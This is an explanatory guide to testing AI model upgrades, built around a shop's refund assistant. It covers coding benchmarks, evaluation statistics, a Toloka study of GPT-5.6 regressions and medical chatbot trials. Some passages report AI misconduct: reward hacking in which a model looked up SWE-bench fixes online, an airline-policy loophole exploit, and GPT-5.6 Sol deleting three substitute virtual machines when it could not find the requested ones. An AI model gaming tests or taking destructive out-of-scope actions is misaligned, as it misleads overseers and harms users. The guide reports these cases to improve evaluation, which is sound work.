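Companies that make coding tools have published the most detailed accounts of their own tests, partly because software is easy to check by running it. GitHub published one of the earlier accounts around the end of 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview were new. The account describes how the company chose models for its coding assistant, Copilot.

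GitHub started with about 100 code projects that passed all their tests. Its engineers changed the code so that some tests failed, then asked a model to make them pass again. This method checks only the end state, so any repair that works is acceptable. It is easy to extend because engineers can introduce many different faults into one working project. Its weakness is that planted faults may be tidier than the bugs developers need help with.

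GitHub tested Copilot's chat feature with more than 1,000 technical questions. Code graded the answers to simple true-or-false questions, and a model with a good record graded the rest. Engineers regularly audited that model's grades.

GitHub ran more than 4,000 automated tests in all. It could run them on a new model without changing the product's code, because Copilot's code-completion feature sent its requests through a proxy server that engineers could point at a different model. The refund assistant would benefit from the same setup. GitHub also ran the tests daily on the models already in use and investigated any decline. A product team that uses a provider's model could run its tests daily to notice when the provider changes something without warning.

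### Cursor: real and vague requests

Cursor builds its test suite, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. A tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that produced it, which gives the company both a task and an example of a good result (*When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*, 2026).

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the team built a private test suite, CursorBench. Public coding tests concentrate on bug fixes, describe each task in unnatural detail, and may already be in the models' training data. They also don't measure qualities developers care about, such as readable code and speed. The median CursorBench request has 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public tests in the comparison. The median CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with seven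 to ten for the public tests.

In one task, a developer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded, and asks the model to look at the logs and fix it. The logs contain unrelated warnings, but the cause is a fault in a separate tool that converts the code before it runs. Anthropic describes two more tasks. In one, the request is only an error trace and the word "fix", and in the other, the user blames the wrong part of the program.

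Smaller suites test behaviour that checking only the final result can miss. One asks questions that the model should answer without editing any code, and another tests how it reacts when a user interrupts. Similar tests could work for the refund assistant. A customer who asks "could I get a refund on this?" may only want to know whether they can get one, and another may interrupt halfway through to say that the broken item was actually the toaster.

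Cursor runs the tests in the same software its customers use. The table gives results for three versions of Cursor's own model, Composer, and for another company's model, GLM-5.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| GLM-5 | 42.7% | 66.9% | 59.6% |

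From Composer 1 to 1.5, scores rose 9.0 points on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7.9 on Terminal-Bench, both public tests, but 6.2 on CursorBench. From 1.5 to 2, the largest gain was on CursorBench, at 17.1 points, compared with 7.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 13.8 on Terminal-Bench. Judged by SWE-bench Multilingual alone, the second upgrade would have looked slightly smaller than the first. GLM-5 beat Composer 1.5 by almost 12 points on Terminal-Bench but scored slightly lower on CursorBench.

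Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so these gaps are only a rough guide. Cursor also trained Composer 2 in a copy of its own product, on problems meant to resemble its users' work, so the model should do especially well on CursorBench. That benefits Cursor's users, but it makes the CursorBench score weaker evidence of how the model would do elsewhere.

CursorBench also records the average cost per task. Cursor reports that, on version 4.1, Gemini 4 Neon scored 63.7% at high effort for $6.54 per task, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.3% at maximum effort for $48.11. If a test suite recorded only passes and failures, the two would look like close substitutes.

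### Meta: tests from production sessions

Cursor's engineers choose and write up their tasks. Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, describe a system that does most of this work automatically at Meta. It starts with sessions in which a developer asked an AI assistant for a change and colleagues later approved the resulting code. It then turns each suitable session into a test:

1. It keeps the developer's request word for word and removes the finished change from the current code.
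2. It drops requests that mention the change by its number, because a model could look up the answer. It also drops automated messages and requests that tests can't judge, such as a request to explain some code.
3. It finds existing tests that the change might affect, and a model removes the irrelevant ones.
4. It runs the remaining tests three times on the code without the change. The first two runs are a warm-up, because the test machines often fail at first for their own reasons. A test stays only if it fails the third time and the failure doesn't look like a machine fault.

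During evaluation, a model gets the request and has to write a change that makes those tests pass. The scoring doesn't use a model grader.

The researchers checked the automatic filters against their own judgement. The first filter, which decides whether tests can judge a request, matched their agreed answer in 87 of 100 cases, while the two people judging had agreed with each other in 85. The second filter, which decides whether a test is relevant, matched them in 43 of 50 cases. Most of the first filter's mistakes were rejections of good requests, which make the test suite smaller but don't distort the scores.

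Tens of thousands of code changes produced 132 usable tasks. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about a percentage point of each other, too close to rank even after three runs each. All three scored clearly higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The suite is biased because every task comes from a session that ended in approved code. This excludes requests that the assistant failed at or that developers gave up on. The suite also leaves out conversations with more than one request. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model performs in long, difficult sessions, where a better model might help most.

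The shop can turn its own conversations into tests in much the same way. It would restore the order to its state before the conversation, delete any note such as "refunded 3 May", and ask an experienced colleague what should have happened. It should include conversations that went badly. If it used only conversations in which the incumbent issued the right refund, the incumbent would score near 100% and the candidate could at best match it.

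Tests built from real work can still give quick results. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) report in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* that Descript, which makes video-editing software, replays real user projects to measure quality, cost, speed and errors within six hours of a model change.

### When the tests are wrong

**Stale journeys.** When a product changes, some of its tests may check things that no longer matter. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, every assistant that follows the new policy will fail the 31-day case. Crous and colleagues recommend regularly reviewing the list of journeys and dropping those that are no longer important. At Meta, tests also stop working because the code keeps changing and some tools needed to run old versions expire after as little as 30 days. Jha and colleagues therefore rebuild the suite from recent sessions instead of preserving an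 old one.

Tests can also become too easy. In Cursor's tests in the summer of 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 67.2% at maximum effort on version 3.2 of CursorBench. It scores 40.9% at the same effort on version 4.1, which has longer and harder tasks. Changing the harness can also change a model's score. According to LLMReference's *CursorBench* (2026), Cursor attributes part of Claude Fable 5.2's score to improvements in Cursor's own prompts and software.

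The public benchmark Terminal-Bench handles this with version numbers. The first number changes when the tasks or their surroundings change, and every model then has to run again. The second changes when only the marking has changed, so the team can re-mark old runs. The shop should number its test versions the same way and save each run's transcript and final database, so that it can correct a faulty check and re-mark the incumbent's old runs even after the provider has retired the model.

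**Over-strict checks.** A test can reject a good result that its author didn't foresee. *Anthropic's Full Practical Guide to Evaluating AI Agents*, on besthub.dev, retells a case from Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and booked a flight in an unexpected way. The model failed the test, although the customer saved money. Whether that should count as a failure depends on the business, since a loophole that saves the customer money may cost the airline money. A person has to decide, and then either change the test or close the loophole.

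Over-strict checks usually wrongly fail the new model more often than the current one, because the team wrote them while watching the current model work. Before counting regressions, someone should read every case that the current model passed and the new model failed.

A model can pass a test by finding the answer instead of working it out. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI auditor check 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro for this behavior. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful runs, the model had looked up the fix, mostly on the public web. When Cursor hid the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. A refund test also gives away its answer if the customer's record is called "expired-return-should-refuse".

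If every refund test involves a broken kettle, the suite can't show whether the candidate mishandles lost parcels. The shop should spread its cases across reasons for a refund, types of customer and ways of writing before adding more of the same kind. It also needs enough cases and repeated runs to tell a regression from chance variation.

Cursor sells access to its own model, Composer, and also runs CursorBench, the suite that ranks Composer against competitors. It gains when customers choose Composer, though Anthropic calls the company an "unusually neutral judge" because its product offers all the major models. Composer 2.5 came third on several independent coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but finished ahead of both on CursorBench when every model used its default settings, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The ranking depended on those settings. On version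 3.2 of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 at high effort scored 58.4% and Composer 2.5 scored 56.1%.

Outsiders can't rerun CursorBench because the tasks are private. Epoch AI publishes the scores too, but it copies them from Cursor's leaderboard, so its figures aren't independent confirmation.

Cursor has disclosed some results that are unfavorable to it. Its own report placed GPT-5.4 above Composer 2, and Jain disclosed that Composer 2.5's score fell even more than Claude's when Cursor blocked access to the answers to SWE-bench Pro. Cursor also warned that Grok 4.5 had an unfair advantage on CursorBench because its training data accidentally included a copy of Cursor's code. A team choosing a model for a coding product can reasonably use CursorBench to compare Claude with Gemini, but the team should test Composer on its own tasks before concluding that Composer beats either.

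## Telling real regressions from chance

Suppose the shop writes 200 new test cases across all its journeys and runs each one once on both models. The incumbent passes 160 (80%) and the candidate passes 170 (85%). The candidate may be better, or the difference may be due to chance.

The 200 cases are only a sample of what customers ask, and a different 200 would give different scores. The models' behaviour also varies, so even the same 200 cases would give slightly different scores if run again. If a model grades the replies, some of its marks will be wrong. The shop can reduce the effects of chance with more cases and more runs, but neither will correct a grader that is consistently too lenient.

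### How much results vary between runs

A language model picks each piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, a model doesn't always give the same answer. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three coding models in two harnesses on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, ten times for each combination of model, harness and temperature. The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the combination, and temperature zero didn't make the scores steadier. Tiny rounding differences on the servers can change a word early in a run, after which the model may approach the problem differently. Some newer models, including the three GPT models that Xu and Wu tested, don't let users set the temperature.

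Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests models on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another, although the software started in the same state each time.

A steady total can hide these changes. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) had GPT-5.4 sort 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. The totals were close, but 94 decisions changed, 39 in one direction and 55 in the other. At that rate, about 17 of the shop's 200 cases would change their result even with the same model. The rate may differ for refund cases, so the shop should run its current model twice on the whole suite and count the changes.

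Runs that reach the same result can also differ in the steps they take. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra three times on each of 100 compliance and data cases. In about two-thirds of the cases where all three runs reached the same decision, the tool calls differed. A refund assistant, for instance, might issue the right refund in all three runs but skip checking the customer's identity in one.

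### What a string of successes proves

If a case passes 90% of the time and the runs are independent, the chance of five passes in a row is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

| Success rate per run | Five passes in five | Ten passes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

Pass^*k* is the probability that all of *k* runs succeed, and pass@*k* is the probability that at least one does. A coding tool that can test its own work and try again may benefit from a high pass@5. The refund assistant needs a high pass^5, because customers won't ask five times. One of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

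A team can't work out pass^5 from the average score. If that model had passed each task 34.4% of the time, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%. The actual figure was much higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time. An average of 90% could likewise come from 100 cases that each pass 90% of the time, or from 90 that always pass and ten that always fail. In the second situation, pass^5 is 90%, and the shop has ten specific faults to fix.

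To estimate pass^k for a case that passed *c* of *m* runs, the team counts the possible groups of *k* runs and finds the share in which every run passed:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *m*. A case that passed eight of ten runs has an estimated pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%. The team then averages the estimates over all its cases.

A test with no failures is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the candidate fails 5% of the time, the chance of 60 runs without a failure is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty clean runs rule out a failure rate of 5% or more at the usual 95% confidence, but not a rate slightly below 5%. With 500 refund conversations a week, that rate would still mean nearly 25 mishandled conversations each week.

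After *n* clean runs, the highest plausible failure rate is about 3/n. To show that the assistant pays unverified customers less than once in 1,000 attempts, the shop would need about 3,000 clean runs. Having the harness block such payments is cheaper and safer.

### Why repeated runs are not extra cases

Running 40 cases five times each gives 200 results, but less information than running 200 different cases once each. If the candidate can't apply the policy on lost parcels correctly, it will probably fail all five runs of the lost-parcel case, and those five failures reveal only one problem.

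In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent tried 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on the other 35.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula for the uncertainty in an average score when each case has several runs:

standard error = √((B + W/N) / M)

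*M* is the number of cases and *N* the number of runs per case. *B* measures how much the true success rate varies between cases, and *W* how much results vary between runs of the same case. Adding runs per case shrinks only the *W* part, while adding cases shrinks both parts.

For the coding agent, which solved about 19.5% of its runs, *B* was roughly 0.104 and *W* roughly 0.053. The formula then gives these errors for its expected score on new tasks of the same kind:

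| Design | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tasks, one run each | 128 | 3.5 |
| 128 tasks, four runs each | 512 | 3.0 |
| 128 tasks, unlimited runs | – | 2.8 |
| 512 tasks, one run each | 512 | 1.8 |

Treating four runs of 128 tasks as 512 independent results would give an error of 1.8 points, when the right figure is 3.0. These 512 runs give only about as much precision as 170 runs, each on a different task. The right error also depends on the question. If the team only wants to know how much the score would move if it ran the same 128 tasks again, the error is 1.0 point.

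About two-thirds of the variance here comes from differences between tasks. This share is the *intraclass correlation*, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) uses to measure how consistently an agent behaves. When the share is high, a team with a limited budget should add cases before it adds runs. It still needs repeated runs to tell whether any one case has got worse. Three to five runs of every case is a reasonable start, with more for the cases that could reveal a blocking failure.

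Different cases can be related too. The shop made several of its tests by changing one fact about the broken kettle, and a model that misunderstands that conversation may fail them all. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of business data work, has many variants of the same scenario and accounts for this with a *bootstrap*. A program draws scenarios at random, each with all its variants and with repeats allowed, until it has as many scenarios as the original set. It then recalculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. GPT-6.1 Sol beat GPT-6 Sol by 12.8 points, with a bootstrap interval of 6.8 to 19.1.

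### Comparing two models case by case

Because both of the shop's models ran the same 200 cases, the shop can compare them one case at a time.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent passes | 146 | 14 |
| Incumbent fails | 24 | 16 |

The candidate newly passes 24 cases and newly fails 14, so its gain is (24 − 14) / 200, or 5 points. The standard error of a paired difference is

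√(24 + 14 − (24 − 14)² / 200) / 200

which is 3.06 points. The 95% interval is therefore about −1 to +11 points. If each model had run its own separate set of 200 cases, the interval would have been wider, at about −2 to +12, because one model might have drawn harder cases.

*McNemar's test* measures how surprising the result would be if the models were equally good. It ignores the 162 cases on which they agreed and treats each of the other 38 as a coin toss, equally likely to favour either model. A split at least as uneven as 24 to 14 happens in about 14% of such sets of tosses (p ≈ 0.14). The usual threshold for calling a difference real is 5%, which would have required a split of at least 26 to 12.

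The data are about as consistent with a gain of 11 points as with a loss of one, so the result doesn't show that the models are equal.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare two runs of the same model. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed items in the first run and 8 in the second, but gave the same verdict on only 11 of the 18. Of the seven verdicts that changed, four switched away from rejection and three switched to it, so the test correctly found no sign of a real change.

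With five runs per case, the shop should calculate each model's pass rate on each case, then take the difference between the two models. The average of the 200 differences is the gain, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by √200. The shop shouldn't put all 1,000 pairs of runs into McNemar's test, because the test would treat runs of the same case as independent.

### A "not worse than" rule

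When the shop only needs to know that the candidate isn't much worse, it can use a *non-inferiority test*. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends this test when a new model has other advantages, such as a lower cost.

Before testing, the shop picks the largest loss it would accept, say 2 points. The candidate passes if the whole interval lies above −2. Here the interval starts at −1, so it passes. The interval also includes zero, so the shop can't conclude the candidate is an improvement.

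Many teams release the candidate unless the test finds a significant loss. This rule rewards bad testing, because a small, noisy test rarely finds anything significant. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, consider a candidate that is really 20 points worse, with an accepted loss of 5 points and a standard error of 10. They calculate that a team using this rule will release the candidate 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a team that requires the confidence interval to rule out a loss of more than 5 points.

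The stricter rule needs a lot of data. The number of cases that gives two equally good models an 80% chance of passing is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / m²

where *d* is the share of cases on which the models' results differ and *m* is the accepted loss. In the shop's test, *d* is 38/200, or 0.19.

| Accepted loss | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 3,700 |
| 5 points | 600 |
| 10 points | 150 |

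With 200 cases and a 2-point limit, an equally good candidate would pass only about one time in ten. The shop's candidate passed because it happened to score 5 points higher. Zhang and colleagues had the same difficulty in a small experiment on recognising handwritten digits. They had about 36 test images per digit and accepted a loss of 3 points. Every update failed, including some that improved average accuracy.

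The shop can make the test more sensitive by running each case several times, which removes some of the chance differences and so lowers *d*. It can also accept a larger loss on minor journeys. It should choose the limit before seeing the results.

The rule can apply to each journey separately, so that a gain on delivery questions can't offset a loss on refunds. If the candidate has to pass on every journey, the shop can test each one at the usual 5% level without correcting for the number of journeys, because a harmful candidate still has to pass the test on the journey it damages. But if the shop tries three harmful candidates on the same cases and releases any that passes, the risk of a harmful release can rise from 5% to about 14%. To keep the risk within 5%, it can test each candidate at a third of that level, or use other cases to choose one candidate and test only that one.

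Small accepted losses also add up. If five upgrades each pass but lose 2 points, the product ends up 10 points worse. The shop should therefore also compare each new model with the original model's saved results.

### Reading the new failures

Someone still has to read the 14 new failures, because McNemar's test doesn't measure how serious each one is. A confirmed blocking failure stops the release regardless of the interval. If ten of the 14 involve returns after the 30-day limit, the candidate has a specific fault that the overall gain doesn't show.

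The reader can separate real regressions from chance by running each of the 14 cases ten more times on both models. The results might look like this:

| Cases | Incumbent's passes in ten | Candidate's passes in ten | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 or 10 | 0 to 2 | Real regression |
| 6 | 6 to 9 | 6 to 9 | Chance |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | Correct result, but the check is too strict |

The original runs shouldn't count towards these totals. The shop picked the cases because the candidate failed in those runs, so including them would make the candidate look worse than it is. For the same reason, the shop should rerun the 24 newly passed cases before counting them as improvements, since some of those passes are luck too.

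Testing many segments for losses produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and the shop tests 20 independent segments at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. The *Holm method* reduces this risk by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) uses a 10% threshold and no correction when it compares the new model's rates of bad behaviour with GPT-5.5's, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could appear to have changed. That may be sensible in a search for early warnings, because checking a false alarm only takes someone an hour of reading.

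### Correcting for a model grader

So far, the shop's checks have been exact. Now suppose a model grader marked the 200 cases and passed 80% of the incumbent's replies and 85% of the candidate's. Let *p* be the true share of correct replies. The grader passes some of those correct replies, at a rate called the true positive rate (TPR). It also passes some of the wrong ones, at the false positive rate (FPR). The pass rate that the shop observes is the sum of the two groups:

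observed pass rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Rearranging gives the true rate:

p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

A TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.40 are close to what Casey and colleagues measured for their best grader. With those values, the incumbent's true rate is (0.80 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 80%, and the candidate's is (0.85 − 0.40) / 0.50, or 90%. The observed rise of 5 points means a true rise of 10, because this grader's mistakes make any difference between the models look half as large.

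Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model graders. A team can also apply it to a target instead of a score, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the shop wants at least 85% of replies to be correct, the observed pass rate should be at least 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.85, or 82.5%.

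The correction doubles the uncertainty as well as the gain, so an interval of −1 to +11 points becomes −2 to +22, and the evidence is no stronger than before. The true interval is even wider, because the shop only has estimates of the TPR and FPR. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how to include both kinds of uncertainty.

One way to tell a real regression from chance is with a bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments made the same point. On 164 pairs labelled by people, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 different ones. Each of the 10,000 bootstrap rounds drew a new sample of papers and new values for GPT-5.4's error rates, then corrected the results for those errors.

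The formula also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both models, which may not be true. Suppose both models answer correctly 80% of the time, but the candidate's wrong replies are more convincing. If the grader passes 65% of them instead of 40%, the candidate's observed rate is 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.20, or 85%. The whole 5-point rise comes from the grader's errors, and the correction doubles it to a false gain of 10 points.

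Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found an example with real models. Mistral Large graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions with known answers. It was bad at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. For Gemma, the judge's true positive rate was only 0.09 above its false positive rate, compared with 0.38 for Qwen.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (points) | 95% interval |
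|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | +4.8 | – |
| Grader's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with the same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected separately for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models gave a much worse result than no correction. The separate correction starts with the share of correct answers in a hand-labelled sample from each model, then adjusts it based on the difference between the grader's pass rates on all the answers and on the sample. This correctly showed Gemma ahead but still overstated its lead.

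The shop should therefore have people label about 100 replies from each model, without knowing which model wrote them, and calculate the grader's TPR and FPR separately for each model. If the rates clearly differ between models, or the TPR is close to the FPR, a corrected score deserves little trust, and the shop would do better to improve the grader's instructions or have people mark the replies. Casey and colleagues included the grader's errors in their statistical comparison at Verint.

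### Toloka's test of GPT-5.6

Toloka's *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* (July 2026) is the most detailed public example of a paired comparison for this kind of product. The company, which sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, tested two new OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra, against GPT-5.5. The tests used 711 private workflows from airlines, fast-food restaurants, logistics, manufacturing, bank HR departments and a travel marketplace.

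In each workflow, the model talked to a simulated user, read the company's policy and changed records with tools. A run passed only if the final database exactly matched what an expert had specified. Every model ran each task five times. Toloka combined each task's five runs into one pass rate, took the difference between models' rates on each task, and weighted the six industries equally.

| Reasoning effort | New model | GPT-5.5 | New model's score | Change (points) | 95% interval |
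|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Sol | 65.7% | 62.0% | −3.7 | −5.7 to −1.8 |
| Medium | Terra | 65.7% | 57.0% | −8.7 | −10.7 to −6.7 |
| Extra high | Sol | 66.2% | 62.2% | −4.0 | −5.9 to −2.1 |
| Extra high | Terra | 66.2% | 59.5% | −6.7 | −8.8 to −4.7 |

All four losses are far larger than chance would explain, even after a Holm correction. They remained when Toloka left out any one industry and when it resampled whole families of similar tasks. The previous upgrade, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, gained 3.0 points on the same tasks, so moving to Sol would have more than cancelled that gain.

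Public tests had suggested the opposite. At their best settings, Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka considered, and Terra beat it on six of seven. In OpenAI's launch figures, Sol scored 18.1% and Terra 15.2% on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, compared with 12.9% for GPT-5.5. The exception for both was the telecom part of τ²-Bench, which also checks the records a model leaves behind. GPT-5.5 scored 93.9% there, Terra 86.3% and Sol 85.1%.

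These results are compatible, because a 4-point loss between two versions is too small to detect by comparing Toloka's scores with a public index of agent tests. Across 17 other models, the two gave nearly the same ranking, but individual models typically fell about 9 points above or below the trend.

Toloka then examined every task that had gone from at least four passes in five to at most one. The four comparisons had 123 such regressions and 30 improvements of the same size. Claude Sonnet reviewed each case twice, so some of the counts are ranges.

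| What went wrong | Cases |
|---|---|
| Surplus action, such as a duplicate ticket | 39–43 |
| Wrong value in the right record | 30–31 |
| Right policy found but misapplied | 23–28 |
| Missing step, or stopped too early | 16–17 |
| Reasonable reading of an ambiguous task | 4 |
| Failure to find information | 3–4 |

In one airline case, GPT-5.6 correctly updated a customer's contact details, then opened an extra ticket that required no action. In a travel case, the model correctly calculated a refund of $662, which excluded a non-refundable $35 fee, but then refunded $697. Toloka says that extra actions and wrong values caused about two-thirds of the strong regressions, although the share is between 56% and 60% by its own counts. The reviewing model also had access to each run's score and the name of the model that produced it, which may have influenced its explanations.

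OpenAI's own tests support the finding about surplus actions. In coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users wanted more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user asked GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others and ran its clean-up on those.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. Moving from medium to extra-high effort changed Sol's score by 0.2 points, with an interval of −1.2 to +1.6. Terra gained 2.5 points, but both models created more unwanted records at the higher setting.

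Simulated users may have caused some of the extra actions. *Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) describes a simulated customer that booked a taxi and then, in about half of its runs, kept asking for the other cars on its list. Toloka's reviewers noticed differences in the simulated user's behaviour in about a fifth of the strong regressions. In 21 of the 22 cases Toloka checked, the new model failed in the same way in at least four of its five runs, so one unlucky run doesn't explain these failures. But GPT-5.6's wording may have prompted the simulated user to repeat a request, which a real customer might not have done, and the model then created a duplicate ticket.

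All the models ran with the same harness and settings, so GPT-5.6 was evaluated as a direct replacement. The test doesn't show how well it would do with prompts tuned for it, such as an instruction to stop once the record is correct. The exact database check is also strict, because it fails a run for a harmless extra ticket that some companies would hardly notice. When Toloka instead gave partial credit or weighted failures by severity, GPT-5.6 still scored lower, but one of the smaller losses was no longer statistically clear.

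The study covers only six industries, so it is weak evidence about any others. When Toloka tested whether the losses would extend to new industries, the p-values ranged from 0.03 to 0.19, and 0.03 is the lowest possible with six industries. The results give an online shop a reason to test for duplicate refunds, but they don't predict its score.

The most serious weakness is that Toloka ran GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, so a hidden change in OpenAI's service could explain part of the difference. Toloka acknowledges that it can't rule this out. A model's name also doesn't always identify one version. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) announced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, continued to use the July version under the same name.

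Toloka also has a commercial interest in the result. It runs a private testing platform for AI labs and businesses, and its advice not to upgrade based on leaderboards helps sell that service. It has released its scripts and the results of each run, so outsiders can check the arithmetic, but it keeps the tasks secret.

There appears to be no public reply from OpenAI and no direct replication. The closest independent evidence is from Xu and Wu, who found both gains and losses between GPT-5.5 and Sol on public questions without tools. They also tested the models one after another, but finished all three within about two weeks. The shop can avoid most of this doubt by alternating between its current model and the candidate within the same week.

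## Trying the candidate with people who use the product

Suppose the shop's candidate has passed its journey tests without a blocking failure or a clear regression. So far it has handled only recorded conversations, scripted messages and simulated users, and a product trial would test it with people who use the product.

Raters who choose between two refusals can't judge from a single reply how a customer would respond or whether she would get what she wanted. A customer who wants $45 back for a broken kettle may forget the order number, misread the reply, argue with it, or close the window and phone the shop. What she types next depends on what the assistant has just written. A simulated user can only imitate this behaviour.

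### A trial in which good models gave little help

A medical trial clearly measured how much people change the result. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes the randomised trial, which Andrew Bean and colleagues ran with nearly 1,300 participants. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted. They had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. One group used a language model, and the control group used other sources, such as web searches or their own judgement.

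When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they identified the condition about 95% of the time. When people consulted the models about the scenarios, the figure was about 35%, according to Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*. People who used a model also made no better decisions than the control group.

*AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that participants often didn't know which details the model needed, and that small differences in the wording of a question led to very different answers. The replies often mixed good advice with bad, and participants struggled to tell them apart. Some also misunderstood or ignored the advice.

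The trial used three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, according to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Current models know more medicine, but these three already did well alone, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain most of the gap. Current models may be better at asking for missing details, but the trial didn't include them.

A test suite can hide the same gap if every refund case starts with the order number and the delivery date, because the cases then resemble the complete scenarios the researchers gave to the models.

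### Newer trials

Google has since run two larger experiments on whether a different prompt helps. Breda and colleagues randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a symptom-checking assistant. The basic version was Gemini 2.0 Flash with an instruction to stick to health topics, so users decided what to mention. The other four had instructions to draw out more information. On average, they included the right diagnosis in their first five suggestions about 28% more often than the basic version did.

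This doesn't overturn Bean's result, because Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's suggestions, not what people decided to do. They also relied on users to report what a doctor had told them, and only 1,228 did. Bean's participants acted out scenarios, so the researchers always knew the right answer but couldn't see how people describe symptoms they really have. A product team faces the same trade-off, because it knows the right outcome in advance when it invents the orders but has to work out afterwards what should have happened when the customers are real.

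*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% of those with a structured prompt felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those with a minimal one. Clinicians who didn't know the study's design also rated the structured conversations as more thorough. But clinicians and users did not reliably like the same conversations, so a team that cares about both opinions has to collect both. The researchers tested only for a correlation above 0.3, so there may still be a weak link.

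That trial also lost most of its participants. Of the 5,960 people who agreed to take part, 1,656 started using an assistant and 802 had a conversation that met the study's criteria. The follow-up survey two weeks later covered 95 conversations. If the shop invites 200 customers to a trial, it should expect to hear back from far fewer.

Effects on people's lives are even harder to measure. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where only some clinicians had a model's help. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the model and 2.0% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial couldn't show whether the model helped,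 even with thousands of patients.

### From expert testers to live customers

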